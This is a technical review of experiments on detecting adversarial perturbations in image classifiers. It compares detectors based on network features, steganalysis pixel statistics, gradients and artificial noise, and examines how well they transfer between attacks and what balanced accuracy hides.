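Gao and colleagues tested the method on three collections of texts and three attacks. Accuracy ranged from 81.2 to 95.8% when the test included only successful attacks, and from 77.5 to 92.0% when the method also had to catch failed ones. In 15 of the 18 combinations, it equalled or beat four earlier detectors, all of which need clean training data. The two runs can be done at the same time, so checking 1,500 texts took 3.58 seconds, compared with 3.42 for classifying them without a check. The method did worst on film reviews, which Gao and colleagues attribute to their length, since an attack can move further from the original in a longer text.

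They interpret the results as evidence that input-specific attacks are closely related to the universal vector, but the test supports a weaker conclusion. Many different vectors can push a text that has barely crossed a boundary back over it, whether or not the attack moved the text along any of them. The probe therefore detects closeness to the boundary. It may wrongly flag a clean text that is difficult for the classifier, and it may miss an attack that goes well past the boundary, as image attacks with a fixed size limit can.

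## Experiments that train and test a detector on the same attack

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on examples of attacks, which Gao and colleagues' probe does not need. For CIFAR-10 they used a 32-layer residual network that labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly. They froze this network and trained the detector on 45,000 images and their perturbed copies, keeping 5,000 more images to choose the best version of the detector. They trained a new detector for every attack and every perturbation size, from 1 to 4 (out of 255) for the $\ell_\infty$ attacks and from 20 to 80 for the iterative $\ell_2$ attack. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of size 80, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each by about 1.4.

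Detectability was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. Larger perturbations generally did more damage and were easier to detect. For the same amount of damage, the fast method was the easiest to detect, the iterative method was harder, and DeepFool was the hardest. The $\ell_2$ versions were slightly harder to detect than the $\ell_\infty$ ones.

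Metzen and colleagues also varied the layer at which the detector branches off. For the fast and iterative methods, a middle layer worked best, where the features are more abstract than pixels but the feature maps still have the full resolution of the image. For DeepFool, the deepest position worked best, possibly because its changes are too small to show much in fine detail, while the deepest features reveal that an image has only just crossed a class boundary. They did not test this explanation, but later work found a similar split between attacks.

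### The attack that the detector failed to learn

Metzen and colleagues used VGG16 and ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes to check whether the result holds for larger photographs and another kind of network. They had 10,000 training images and 500 test images. They attached the detector after the fourth pooling layer, by which point VGG16 has halved the resolution four times.

At the perturbation sizes used to compare attacks, detectability was 85% for the $\ell_2$ version of DeepFool, 87% for the iterative $\ell_\infty$ attack, 89% for the fast method, 90% for the iterative $\ell_2$ attack and 91% for the $\ell_\infty$ version of DeepFool. DeepFool was capped at a change of 6 per value because it otherwise sometimes produced visible distortions. With 1,000 test inputs, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

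The detector failed in one case, the iterative $\ell_2$ attack at its smallest size, 400, where its accuracy never rose above 50%. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, so a size of 400 is a change of about 1 per value. Even these faint perturbations contain a pattern that can be learned, because a detector trained on the same attack at size 1,200 was 78% accurate on them. Metzen and colleagues suspect that training on the faint perturbations got stuck in a poor solution, and they think that another architecture, attachment point or training setting might have worked.

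Faintness alone doesn't explain the failure, since the $\ell_2$ perturbations on CIFAR-10 were about as faint per value. The ImageNet detector was trained on fewer than a quarter as many images, each with 49 times as many values. This may have made a faint signal harder to detect.

A high score on new images shows that the perturbations share a pattern. They may also share one when the score is low, because that detector may have failed to learn it, so the score gives only a lower bound on how regular the perturbations are.

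### Is it the uniform step?

Metzen and colleagues suggested that the detector responds to a displacement towards a nearby class boundary, but several simpler cues could produce the same scores. The detector may respond to the uniform step that the fast method leaves in nearly every pixel value. It may also respond to high-frequency texture, since perturbations tend to look like fine static, or to disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar values in a photograph.

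The ImageNet scores are evidence against the uniform step being the main cue. The iterative $\ell_\infty$ attack at size 2 moves each value by up to 2. The iterative $\ell_2$ attack at size 800 produces a perturbation of about the same overall length, but it follows the gradient itself, so its changes vary in size from value to value. Detectability was 87% for the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 90% for the $\ell_2$ attack. The detector therefore did not need a uniform step, though one may still make detection easier.

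Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) got more mixed results in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, with a detector that received the image together with its saliency map. This map is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each pixel, and it shows which pixels most influence the decision. On CIFAR-10, the detector correctly labelled 98% of clean images and 98% of perturbed ones for the fast method and the iterative $\ell_\infty$ attack, but only 91% of each for the iterative $\ell_2$ attack. On ten ImageNet classes, the $\ell_2$ attack was, if anything, the easiest to detect, and the detector correctly labelled 93% of clean images and 94% of perturbed ones.

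The same paper describes a simplified copy of the 2017 detector that uses only the output of the classifier's first layer. It caught 99.0% of perturbed images. The paper also reports a "false positive rate" of 99.1%, which must be a mistake for the share of clean images it accepted. First-layer filters respond to edges and textures in small patches, so the detector has little information about classes or the boundaries between them. The paper doesn't name the dataset or the attack, but if the result is typical, a detector can score very highly without anything like the mechanism that Metzen and colleagues proposed.

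### Pixel statistics without the network

Steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images, offers a cleaner test. Hiding a message usually changes many pixel values slightly, much as an attack does. Steganalysts have long looked for the traces these changes leave in the relations between neighbouring pixels.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, applied two standard sets of steganalysis features to attacks on VGG-16. The smaller set, SPAM, starts from the differences between adjacent pixels. Along a row these are

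$$A_{i,j} = X_{i,j} - X_{i,j+1}$$

where $X_{i,j}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. SPAM then estimates how likely each difference is, given the two before it:

$$M_{x,y,z} = \Pr\big(A_{i,j+2} = x \mid A_{i,j+1} = y,\; A_{i,j} = z\big)$$

The smaller feature set keeps only differences between −3 and 3, which gives $7^3 = 343$ probabilities. These are averaged over the horizontal and vertical directions, and separately over the diagonals, for 686 numbers per image. The larger set, SRM, uses 45 different rules to predict each pixel from its neighbours, subtracts the pixel from each prediction, and counts how often particular groups of four neighbouring errors occur, which produces 34,671 numbers. A combination of simple linear classifiers then learns to tell clean images from attacked ones.

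Neither set uses information about VGG-16 or its classes. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also tested an earlier detector that reads only activations in the classifier's late layers. They trained each detector on 25,000 ImageNet photographs and their attacked copies, then tested it on 10,000 more. The table gives the average of each detector's accuracies on clean and attacked images.

| What the detector reads | Fast method, size 2 | Iterative method, size 2 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
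|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 94.6% | 94.1% | 85.2% | 68.7% |
| SRM | 97.7% | 96.8% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Late-layer activations | 83.0% | 78.6% | 59.3% | 52.6% |

A detector can therefore do well on the attack it was trained on without any information about class boundaries. For the fast and iterative methods, SPAM's 686 statistics about adjacent pixels are enough. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, both in versions without a uniform step, still disturb neighbouring pixels enough for SRM to detect most of their adversarial images. SPAM scores lower on these two attacks, which may be due to either the missing uniform step or the smaller perturbations, since the two change together.

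Disturbed neighbours and high-frequency texture can't be separated using the table. The two descriptions largely coincide, because subtracting one pixel from the next is a crude filter that removes smooth areas and keeps fine detail. Liu and colleagues warn that their method works less well on small pictures such as those in CIFAR-10, so pixel statistics may explain less of the 2017 CIFAR-10 result than of the ImageNet one.

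The detector in the table scores poorly on late layers, whereas Metzen and colleagues detected DeepFool best from deep features. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the detector in the table uses a coarse coding of the activations, while Metzen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the full feature maps. The late layers may contain a signal that the coarse coding misses.

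Liu and colleagues then used the network to estimate which pixels an attack would be most likely to change, mostly from the size of the gradient at each pixel, and gave those pixels more weight. This raised the average for SPAM against the Carlini-Wagner attack from 68.7% to 81.6%, and for SRM from 89.5% to 92.9%. Against the fast method at size 2, SRM gained less than half a point. Knowing where the classifier is sensitive therefore helps mainly when the pixel traces are faint. The weights depend on how likely each pixel is to change, not on whether it will become brighter or darker, so the gain isn't evidence that the detector recognises a direction.

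*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) used a much simpler detector, based on a fixed rule. It predicted each pixel as half the sum of its four direct neighbours minus a quarter of the sum of its four diagonal ones. It then averaged the prediction errors over the image, giving more weight to areas where pixels are easy to predict. The alarm threshold was the highest average among 50,000 clean handwritten digits, so no attacked images were used before the test.

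The attack was projected gradient descent, a close relative of the iterative method. The detector missed every attack that changed pixels by up to 5% of the brightness range. It caught 53% at 10%, 98% at 15% and all of them at 20%. Perturbations of the same size were much harder to detect against an adversarially trained network, where the detector caught 1% at 20%, 5% at 30% and 85% at 40%.

Boundary tilting predicts such a difference for perturbations of a fixed size. Schöttle and colleagues' explanation is that attacks on the adversarially trained network change more pixels by similar amounts, so each pixel stays closer to the value predicted from its neighbours. The two explanations are compatible. Natural images rarely contain patterns like fine static, in which neighbouring pixels differ, so the data vary little in those directions. Pixel statistics therefore roughly describe the data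 manifold, and detectors that use them do detect images that lie off it. These results don't support the other half of the 2017 explanation, that the detector recognises movement towards a boundary.

### How close the image is to a boundary

Pixel traces become harder to detect as attacks get better at finding small perturbations. In *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested SRM features against newer attacks on ResNet34, an ImageNet classifier. They used only images whose label the attack had changed. SRM was 99.7% accurate on projected gradient descent and 87.2% on the Carlini-Wagner attack, close to the earlier result. Its accuracy fell to 65.6% on DDN, an attack that searches for very small $\ell_2$ perturbations.

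Chen and colleagues noticed that the classifier was much less confident about the images DDN had altered. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image just past the class boundary, where the two highest scores are nearly equal. Attacks that make larger changes push the image further into the new class, so the classifier becomes more confident in its wrong answer.

They built a detector with two separate networks, which they call streams. The image stream reads the pixels. The gradient stream reads $|\nabla_x L(x)|$, the size of the gradient at each pixel, with

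$$L(x) = -\log p_{\text{top}}(x)$$

where $p_{\text{top}}(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer. A large $L$ means low confidence, and the gradient shows which pixels affect that confidence. The detector adds the scores of the two streams. Chen and colleagues then removed one part at a time and measured accuracy again.

| Version of the detector | DDN | Carlini-Wagner |
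|---|---|---|
| Both streams | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Gradient stream only | 91.1% | 68.5% |
| Image stream only | 76.2% | 92.2% |
| Small network that reads only the class scores | 75.8% | 60.6% |

This comparison separates the cues better than any of the others. The detector recognises DDN mainly from the gradient and the Carlini-Wagner attack mainly from the pixels, so no single cue explains detection in general. Chen and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with a setting that makes it continue a little beyond the boundary, which probably weakened the low-confidence cue. If so, the best cue depends partly on how the attack is configured. The split also resembles the 2017 result for DeepFool, which likewise stops just after crossing a boundary and was easiest to detect at the deepest layer.

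The gradient stream must use more than low confidence, because it beats the network that takes the class scores as input by 15 points on DDN. It could also use the direction to the nearest boundary, since the gradient of the confidence is nearly perpendicular to the boundary at points close to it. But Chen and colleagues removed the signs of the gradient before passing it to the detector, and the image and gradient streams stay separate until the last step. The detector therefore reached 91.5% and 96.1% even though it could not compare the direction of the disturbance in the pixels with that of the gradient, which the directional explanation requires.

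The saliency detector could in principle compare the image with its gradient map, because one network receives both. On ten ImageNet classes it caught 84 to 94% of attacked images, depending on the attack, which isn't clearly better than detectors that can't make this comparison. The paper doesn't report a score for the same network without the gradient map, so it is unclear how much the map contributed.

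### Random noise as a control

One way to test the directional explanation is to add random noise of the same size as the perturbations to images. If the detector has learned the directions of nearby boundaries, it should let most of these images pass, because random noise has almost no component in any particular direction. It should flag them if it has instead learned to detect fine-grained noise.

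For detectors based on pixel statistics, there are good reasons to expect alarms. Researchers developed SPAM and SRM to detect hidden messages, whose pixel changes have nothing to do with any classifier. Another method, from *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018), comes with a mathematical argument that makes the same point. It treats each colour channel as a matrix $A$ and computes the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$. The few large ones carry the broad shapes in the picture, and the many small ones carry fine detail. For any perturbation $E$,

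$$|\sigma_i(A+E) - \sigma_i(A)| \leq \|E\|_2$$

where $\|E\|_2$ is the largest singular value of $E$. The same absolute change is negligible for a large singular value but can be several times as big as a small one. The method therefore flags an image if its small singular values fall outside the range that is usual for clean images.

With the range set so that the method flagged about 10% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it caught 90% of images with small perturbations and 78 to 81% of those with the largest. It detected all three tested attacks about equally well without training on any of them, but it missed extremely faint perturbations. The inequality holds for every $E$, including random noise, although the paper presents it as a difference between clean and adversarial images. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that the method detects anything specific to attacks.

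A more recent experiment comes closer to a control. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, compares a new detector with several established ones. One of them, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how unusual an image's features are at each layer of the classifier:

$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c\; -\big(f_\ell(x) - \mu_{c,\ell}\big)^\top\, \Sigma_\ell^{-1}\, \big(f_\ell(x) - \mu_{c,\ell}\big)$$

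Here $f_\ell(x)$ denotes the features at layer $\ell$, $\mu_{c,\ell}$ their average over clean images of class $c$, and $\Sigma_\ell$ their covariance. As in the detector by Goel and Moulin, the inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean data vary little. A linear model then combines the layers, trained to separate images attacked with the fast method from clean images and images with added noise.

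Because the noisy images count as harmless during training, training rewards this detector for finding something that attacked images have and noisy ones lack. But Rojas tests it only on clean and attacked images, so the results don't show how often it would mistake noise for an attack. The thesis also doesn't give the size of the noise. If the noise was much weaker than the attacks, the detector could still treat any large disturbance as an attack.

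Even random noise of the same length is an imperfect control, because its texture differs from a perturbation's. A stricter control would reverse the sign of each perturbation and test the detector on both $x - r(x)$ and $x + r(x)$. The two changes have the same size and texture, but one moves the image towards the nearest boundary and the other moves it away. A detector that flags both equally often can't depend on direction. None of these papers reports this test, which would take little compute to run on any existing detector.

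### What balanced accuracy hides

All these experiments test detectors on about as many attacked images as clean ones. On such a test, accuracy is the average of the hit rate $h$ (the share of attacked images that raise an alarm) and the share of clean images that don't, or $\frac{1}{2}(h + 1 - f)$, where $f$ is the false-alarm rate. In use, attacks would be much rarer. If a share $\pi$ of all images are attacked, the share of alarms that are genuine is

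$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the earlier example, where one image in a thousand is attacked and the detector is 90% accurate on both attacked and clean images, 0.9% of alarms are genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine at the same hit rate, the detector could flag at most about one clean image in 1,100.

Detectors with the same balanced accuracy can differ greatly in the share of their alarms that are genuine. A detector that catches every attack but flags 20% of clean images also has a balanced accuracy of 90%, yet only 0.5% of its alarms are genuine. If a detector instead misses 20% of attacks and never flags a clean image, its balanced accuracy is still 90%, but all of its alarms are genuine. The next table applies the formula to measured rates, again assuming that one image in a thousand is attacked.

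| Detector and attack | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRM, fast method at size 2 | 97.9% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| SRM, DeepFool | 94.9% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| SRM, Carlini-Wagner | 90.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% |
| Saliency, fast method, ten ImageNet classes | 90% | 8% | 1.1% |
| Saliency, Carlini-Wagner, ten ImageNet classes | 84% | 11% | 0.8% |

A stricter alarm threshold would raise the figures in the last column but miss more attacks, and the published figures cover only one threshold per detector. Schöttle and colleagues chose a strict threshold and saw no false alarms in 10,000 clean test digits, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.03%. Even at that rate, roughly three-quarters of the alarms for large perturbations would be genuine. However, the detector misses small perturbations altogether, and it was tested on digits on a plain black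 background, which are far easier to predict than photographs.

Rojas accounts for false alarms by reporting the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate, up to a false-alarm rate of 20%. Dividing this area by 0.2 gives the average hit rate over that range, which would be 10% for random guessing. The averages below are for the Mahalanobis detector tested on the fast method, the attack it was trained on.

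| Size of the perturbation (out of 255) | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 31% | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 100% | 61% | 99% | 55% |
| 16 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 87% |
| 32 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 99.5% |

On ImageNet, the smallest perturbations matter most because they already cut the accuracy of the classifier, a ResNet-18, from 68.5% to 4%. The detector did little better than guessing at that size. On CIFAR-10, the drop in detection at the largest size shows that larger perturbations aren't always easier to detect. Rojas does not say how large the perturbations in the training set were, so a mismatch in size between training and test could explain both weak results.

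In 2018, Liu and colleagues used SRM features to detect 97.9% of fast-method perturbations half as large on ImageNet, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. The comparison is loose because they trained their detector on perturbations of the same size as those they tested, and they attacked a different classifier. It still suggests that, for this attack, the relations between neighbouring pixels can be a better cue than the classifier's own features.

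## Whether a detector carries over to other attacks

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on the same attack they were trained on, but an attacker can use a different one. Metzen and colleagues claim that a detector's success on a new attack depends mainly on whether the two attacks select consistently among the perturbations that would work. Testing this claim requires a precise definition of consistency.

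Let $P_A$ be the distribution of images that attack $A$ produces and $P_B$ the distribution for attack $B$. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set $S$ of images:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_A,P_B) = \sup_{S}\,\big|P_A(S)-P_B(S)\big|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The images that a detector flags form one such set, so its hit rates on the two attacks satisfy

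$$|h_A - h_B| \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_A,P_B)$$

This is true of any fixed detector, regardless of its training. Two attacks are consistent in one sense if they return exactly the same perturbed image for most photographs. If they do so for 90% of photographs, the total variation distance between their outputs is at most 0.1, so the detector's hit rates on the two attacks differ by at most 10 percentage points.

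Two real attacks almost never produce identical perturbations, so a useful definition has to allow for similar ones. Suppose the perturbations that $A$ and $B$ produce for any given image are at most $\delta$ apart in $\ell_2$ distance, and the detector's score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then if an image perturbed by $A$ scores more than $L\delta$ above the alarm threshold, the detector also flags the version perturbed by $B$. This guarantee is useful only if $L$ is small, but the detector is itself a neural network, so a tiny change to its input can change its score a lot.

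A detector therefore transfers between two attacks when their distributions overlap. It can also transfer without overlap, because two attacks can produce entirely different images that share the one feature the detector responds to.

### Small shifts and large ones

A simple example shows how this can happen, and why a detector can transfer from one attack to another but not the other way round. Suppose a detector scores images along a single direction, and the scores of clean images are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attack $A$ raises every score by 2, and attack $B$ raises every score by 4. The best threshold for balanced accuracy is halfway between the clean and attacked means, which is 1 for a detector fitted to $A$ and 2 for one fitted to $B$. A third attack moves images at right angles to this direction, so their scores stay the same.

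| Detector | Hit rate on $A$ | Hit rate on $B$ | Hit rate on the third attack | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1, fitted to $A$ | 84% | 99.9% | 16% | 16% |
| Threshold 2, fitted to $B$ | 50% | 98% | 2% | 2% |

The detector fitted to the smaller shift catches nearly all of the larger one, while the detector fitted to the larger shift misses half of the smaller one. The total variation distance between the scores for $A$ and $B$ is 0.68 in both directions, so the distance alone can't account for the difference. It only limits how bad transfer can get. (A threshold of 3 would reach the limit, with hit rates of 16% and 84%.)

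Both detectors flag images from the third attack only as often as clean images, however large the perturbation is. For directions in between, the score rises by the part of the shift that lies along the detector's direction. An attack that moves images by 4 at an angle of 60 degrees to that direction raises the score by 2, the same as $A$. The hit rate therefore depends on both the direction and the size of the shift, and can't by itself distinguish their effects.

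### The transfer results of 2017

Metzen and colleagues tested whether detectors transfer between perturbations of different sizes from the same attack. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on larger ones, but detectors trained on large perturbations did not work well on small ones. The ImageNet results were roughly the same, except that only a detector trained on larger perturbations could recognise the faintest ones from the iterative $\ell_2$ attack. The threshold example predicts the usual pattern. Inconsistent choices are unlikely to explain it, because the same algorithm with a different size limit should move an image in much the same direction.

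For transfer between attacks on the ten ImageNet classes, they published the full set of accuracies:

| Trained on | Fast | Iterative $\ell_\infty$ | Iterative $\ell_2$ | DeepFool $\ell_2$ | DeepFool $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative $\ell_\infty$ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Iterative $\ell_2$ | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
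| DeepFool $\ell_2$ | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool $\ell_\infty$ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The detector trained on $\ell_\infty$ DeepFool scores 0.81 to 0.91 on all five attacks, and on the fast method it does as well as the detector trained on that method. But the detector trained on the fast method scores 0.89 on that method and only 0.61 on $\ell_2$ DeepFool.

That drop of 0.28 in balanced accuracy is a drop of 0.56 in the hit rate, because the clean images are the same in both tests. The total variation distance between the images from the two attacks must therefore be at least about 0.56. Yet the detector trained on $\ell_2$ DeepFool scores 0.84 on the fast method, almost the same as on the attack it was trained on. The distributions overlap too little to guarantee this result, so the detector must have found a feature that both sets of images share.

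Size could explain some of the asymmetry, because DeepFool usually makes smaller changes than the fast method. But it is not the whole explanation, because $\ell_\infty$ DeepFool should be hard to detect if it shifts the detector's score only slightly, and it was the easiest of the five attacks to detect when the detector was trained on the same attack. The variety of sizes may also matter. DeepFool makes each perturbation about as large as the image requires, so a detector trained on it learns from perturbations of many sizes, while the fast method provides only one.

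The two versions of the iterative method are a harder test of the direction explanation. They differ mainly in whether they follow the gradient or its signs, and their perturbations have about the same $\ell_2$ length. For a single step, the angle between the two directions is about 37 degrees, so about 80% of the shift would remain along the original direction. In the one-dimensional example, a detector with 90% accuracy on its own attack would have about 84% on the other. The detector trained on the $\ell_2$ version scored 0.61 on the $\ell_\infty$ version. The attacks can diverge more over ten steps than in one, but the detector may also depend on texture, such as how the size of the change varies from pixel to pixel.

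On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did not transfer well to the other attacks. Detectors trained on the iterative method transferred relatively well to DeepFool and worked well on the fast method, but those trained on the fast method did not work well on the iterative one. Detectors also transferred well between the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions of the same method on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet they did so for DeepFool but not for the iterative method. Metzen and colleagues' general rule that detectors carry over to similar and weaker attacks therefore has exceptions in their own results, including DeepFool on CIFAR-10, where it was the strongest attack.

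The layer where the detector was attached may be one cause. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool detectors were attached to the deepest layer available and the others to a middle layer, whereas on ImageNet every detector was attached at the same place. A deep detector may have learned to recognise images just past a decision boundary, and the iterative method pushes images well past it. Retraining the CIFAR-10 DeepFool detectors at the middle layer would test this.

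*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper reversal, this time between classifiers. One of its baselines is the Mahalanobis detector, in two versions, one tuned for each attack and one given no information about the attack. The two versions have identical scores on the fast method, which suggests that the second was tuned on that method alone.

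With ResNet34 as the classifier, the second version had an AUC of 0.92 on the fast method but only 0.13 on projected gradient descent. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the detector usually rated attacked images as more normal than clean ones. Tuning it for projected gradient descent raised the AUC to 0.92, so the features did contain a usable signal. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer classifier, the version set up without knowledge of the attack had an AUC of 0.96 on the fast method and 0.98 on projected gradient descent.

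Both cases involved the same two attacks, so consistency can't be a fixed property of the attacks. It could still depend on the attacks and the classifier together, since the classifier determines which perturbations work. If so, we can't use the claim to predict anything about a new classifier until someone measures how similar the perturbations are. Neither Metzen and colleagues nor Krakover and colleagues measured this.

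### Telling attacks apart

Experiments on attack signatures come closer to such a measurement, because a classifier can identify the attack that produced an image only if the attacks differ. Nicholson and Emanuele used five attacks on ten ImageNet classes: the fast method, projected gradient descent in its $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions, Square (which searches for a perturbation using only the classifier's outputs) and a visible patch. They used four sizes of each of the first four attacks, making 17 categories in all. Given only the perturbation, a ResNet50 identified the attack and size correctly 99.4% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Given the attacked image, where the perturbation is mixed with the photograph, its accuracy was 55%, and the JPEG fingerprint raised this to 85%.

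Small perturbations and the $\ell_2$ version of projected gradient descent were the hardest to identify. Adding four more perturbation sizes, closely spaced, for the $\ell_2$ attack lowered identification accuracy from 85% to 72% with the fingerprint, but only to 97% with the true perturbation.

Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, found the same gap on CIFAR-10. Their network sorted images into clean ones and five kinds of attack. It was right 57.5% of the time from the image alone and 94.2% when it also received the true perturbation. On clean images, the image-only version was right 12% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They then trained a second network to reconstruct the clean image, and estimated the perturbation by subtracting the reconstruction from the input. With this estimate, accuracy was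 again 94.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy was 85.5% with the estimate and 95.7% with the true perturbation.

The estimate may differ from the true perturbation, because the reconstructing network was also trained to make the attacks easier to tell apart. But the system uses only the attacked image, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the distributions of images from two attacks. On CIFAR-10, it correctly identified the attack for 99.9% of the images from projected gradient descent and 97.4% of those from DeepFool. It therefore mistook at most 2.6% of the DeepFool images for projected gradient descent, so the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.97.

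With a distance that large, the inequality at the start of this section is so weak that a detector could satisfy it while catching practically every image from one attack and practically none from the other. When detectors do transfer between such attacks, the attacks must share a feature even though they produce different images. The inequality is more useful when applied to the detector's scores than to the images, because the scores can overlap even when the images don't.

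Different attacks may still push an image towards the same wrong label. To check whether their network was using the wrong labels as a shortcut, Nicholson and Emanuele compared the labels that projected gradient descent and Square produced. The distributions of labels were quite similar for both attacks and at different perturbation sizes. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, the most common wrong label was the same in every case they show. They conclude that the classifier's boundaries largely determine the new label. In the earlier example of the cat near "dog" and "frog", both attacks would then push it towards "dog", but with perturbations that a network can easily tell apart. This supports the geometric half of the consistency claim, at least for these two attacks. A detector could therefore fail to transfer if it had learned the texture of the perturbation rather than the label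 it leads to.

Souri and colleagues measured, for each filter in the attacked network, how unusual the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights was. The unusual gradients were mainly in the last layers for projected gradient descent and the $\ell_2$ Carlini-Wagner attack, in the earlier layers for DeepFool, and in almost all layers for the $\ell_\infty$ Carlini-Wagner attack. A detector that reads one layer may therefore miss an attack that shows up most clearly in another. The DeepFool result need not conflict with the 2017 finding that the deepest layer was best for detecting that attack, because the 2017 experiment measured features that a detector could use, not unusual gradients.

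Signatures depend on the network and the dataset as well as the attack. Dotter and colleagues could identify which of three networks an attack had targeted. When they used the $\ell_\infty$ versions of the fast method and DeepFool, they identified the attack with only 50 to 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but with 99% or higher on handwritten digits.

A classifier that can name known attacks cannot necessarily detect new ones. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which deals with network traffic rather than images, acknowledges this limitation in its own classifier. The classifier named eight attacks with 97% accuracy, but it can only choose among the attacks it knows, so it would give a new attack one of those names.

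### Perturbation Forgery

In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2024, since revised), Wang, Li and colleagues propose training a detector on artificial noise so that it can detect new attacks. They assume that the perturbations of different attacks have similar distributions. If so, a detector trained on noise from the whole neighbourhood of one attack's distribution will also have covered the distributions of the others.

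The theory models the perturbations of each attack as normally distributed noise, cut off at the size limit, with mean $\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel value. It measures closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one has to move the probability of one distribution to turn it into the other. Ignoring the cut-off, the standard formula for two such distributions in $d$ dimensions is

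$$W_2^2 = \|\mu_A-\mu_B\|_2^2 + d\,(\sigma_A-\sigma_B)^2$$

so attacks with similar means and standard deviations are close. The theorem in the paper states essentially this. It does not establish that real attacks have similar means and standard deviations, and the definition of closeness is weak, because it only asks for the distance to be below some positive number. Any two distributions at a finite distance meet that condition.

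The premise has other problems. A clean image's perturbation is zero everywhere, which by the same measure is also close to every attack that makes small changes, so closeness alone can't explain why the detector flags attacked images and lets clean ones pass. Two distributions can also be very close in Wasserstein distance without overlapping at all. Their total variation distance is then 1, and there is no guarantee about hit rates. Finally, the normal distribution poorly describes the fast method's uniform steps.

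In practice, the procedure doesn't need the theory to be exact. Wang and colleagues run the fast method on 1,000 images and estimate the mean $\hat\mu$ of the perturbations and their covariance $\hat\Sigma$, which records how changes in different pixels go together. For each batch $i$ of training images, they alter both at random:

$$\hat\mu_i = \hat\mu + \alpha_i m_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma_i = \hat\Sigma + \beta_i V_i$$

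Here $m_i$ and $V_i$ are a random vector and a random matrix, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are random numbers that control the strength of the alteration. The method draws noise from the new distribution and restricts it to edges within the parts of the photograph that stand out or matter most to a classifier. It then adds the noise to half of the batch and trains a network to tell the two halves apart, without using any images produced by an attack.

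Wang and colleagues highlight a score of 0.9931, which is an AUC, not an accuracy. They measured it on a single attack, the momentum iterative method (a variant of the iterative method), using a hundred ImageNet classes and perturbations of up to 4 out of 255. If the detector's scores for clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal spread, this AUC would mean that the detector catches about 65% of attacked images when it flags one clean image in a thousand.

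The main competing detectors are EPSAD, which uses a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise step by step), and SPAD, which, like Perturbation Forgery, trains on artificial perturbations. The first column of scores below averages eight attacks, most of them gradient-based. The next three columns cover attacks that use generative adversarial networks, and the two after those cover attacks that use diffusion models.

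| Detector | Eight attacks, average | CDA | TTP | M3D | Diff-Attack | Diff-PGD | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 4.9 |
| EPSAD | 0.996 | 0.967 | 0.700 | 0.727 | 0.470 | 0.151 | 396.8 |
| SPAD | 0.984 | 0.939 | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.888 | 4.6 |

EPSAD had the higher AUC on six of the eight attacks in the first column, though it took about 80 times as long. Perturbation Forgery's main advantage in accuracy is on the generative attacks, which change detailed and conspicuous areas more strongly than the background. EPSAD's AUC of 0.151 on Diff-PGD means it usually rated the attacked image as more natural than the clean one. This may be because a diffusion model helped make the attacked images, so they fit the detector's criterion for a natural image better than real photographs do.

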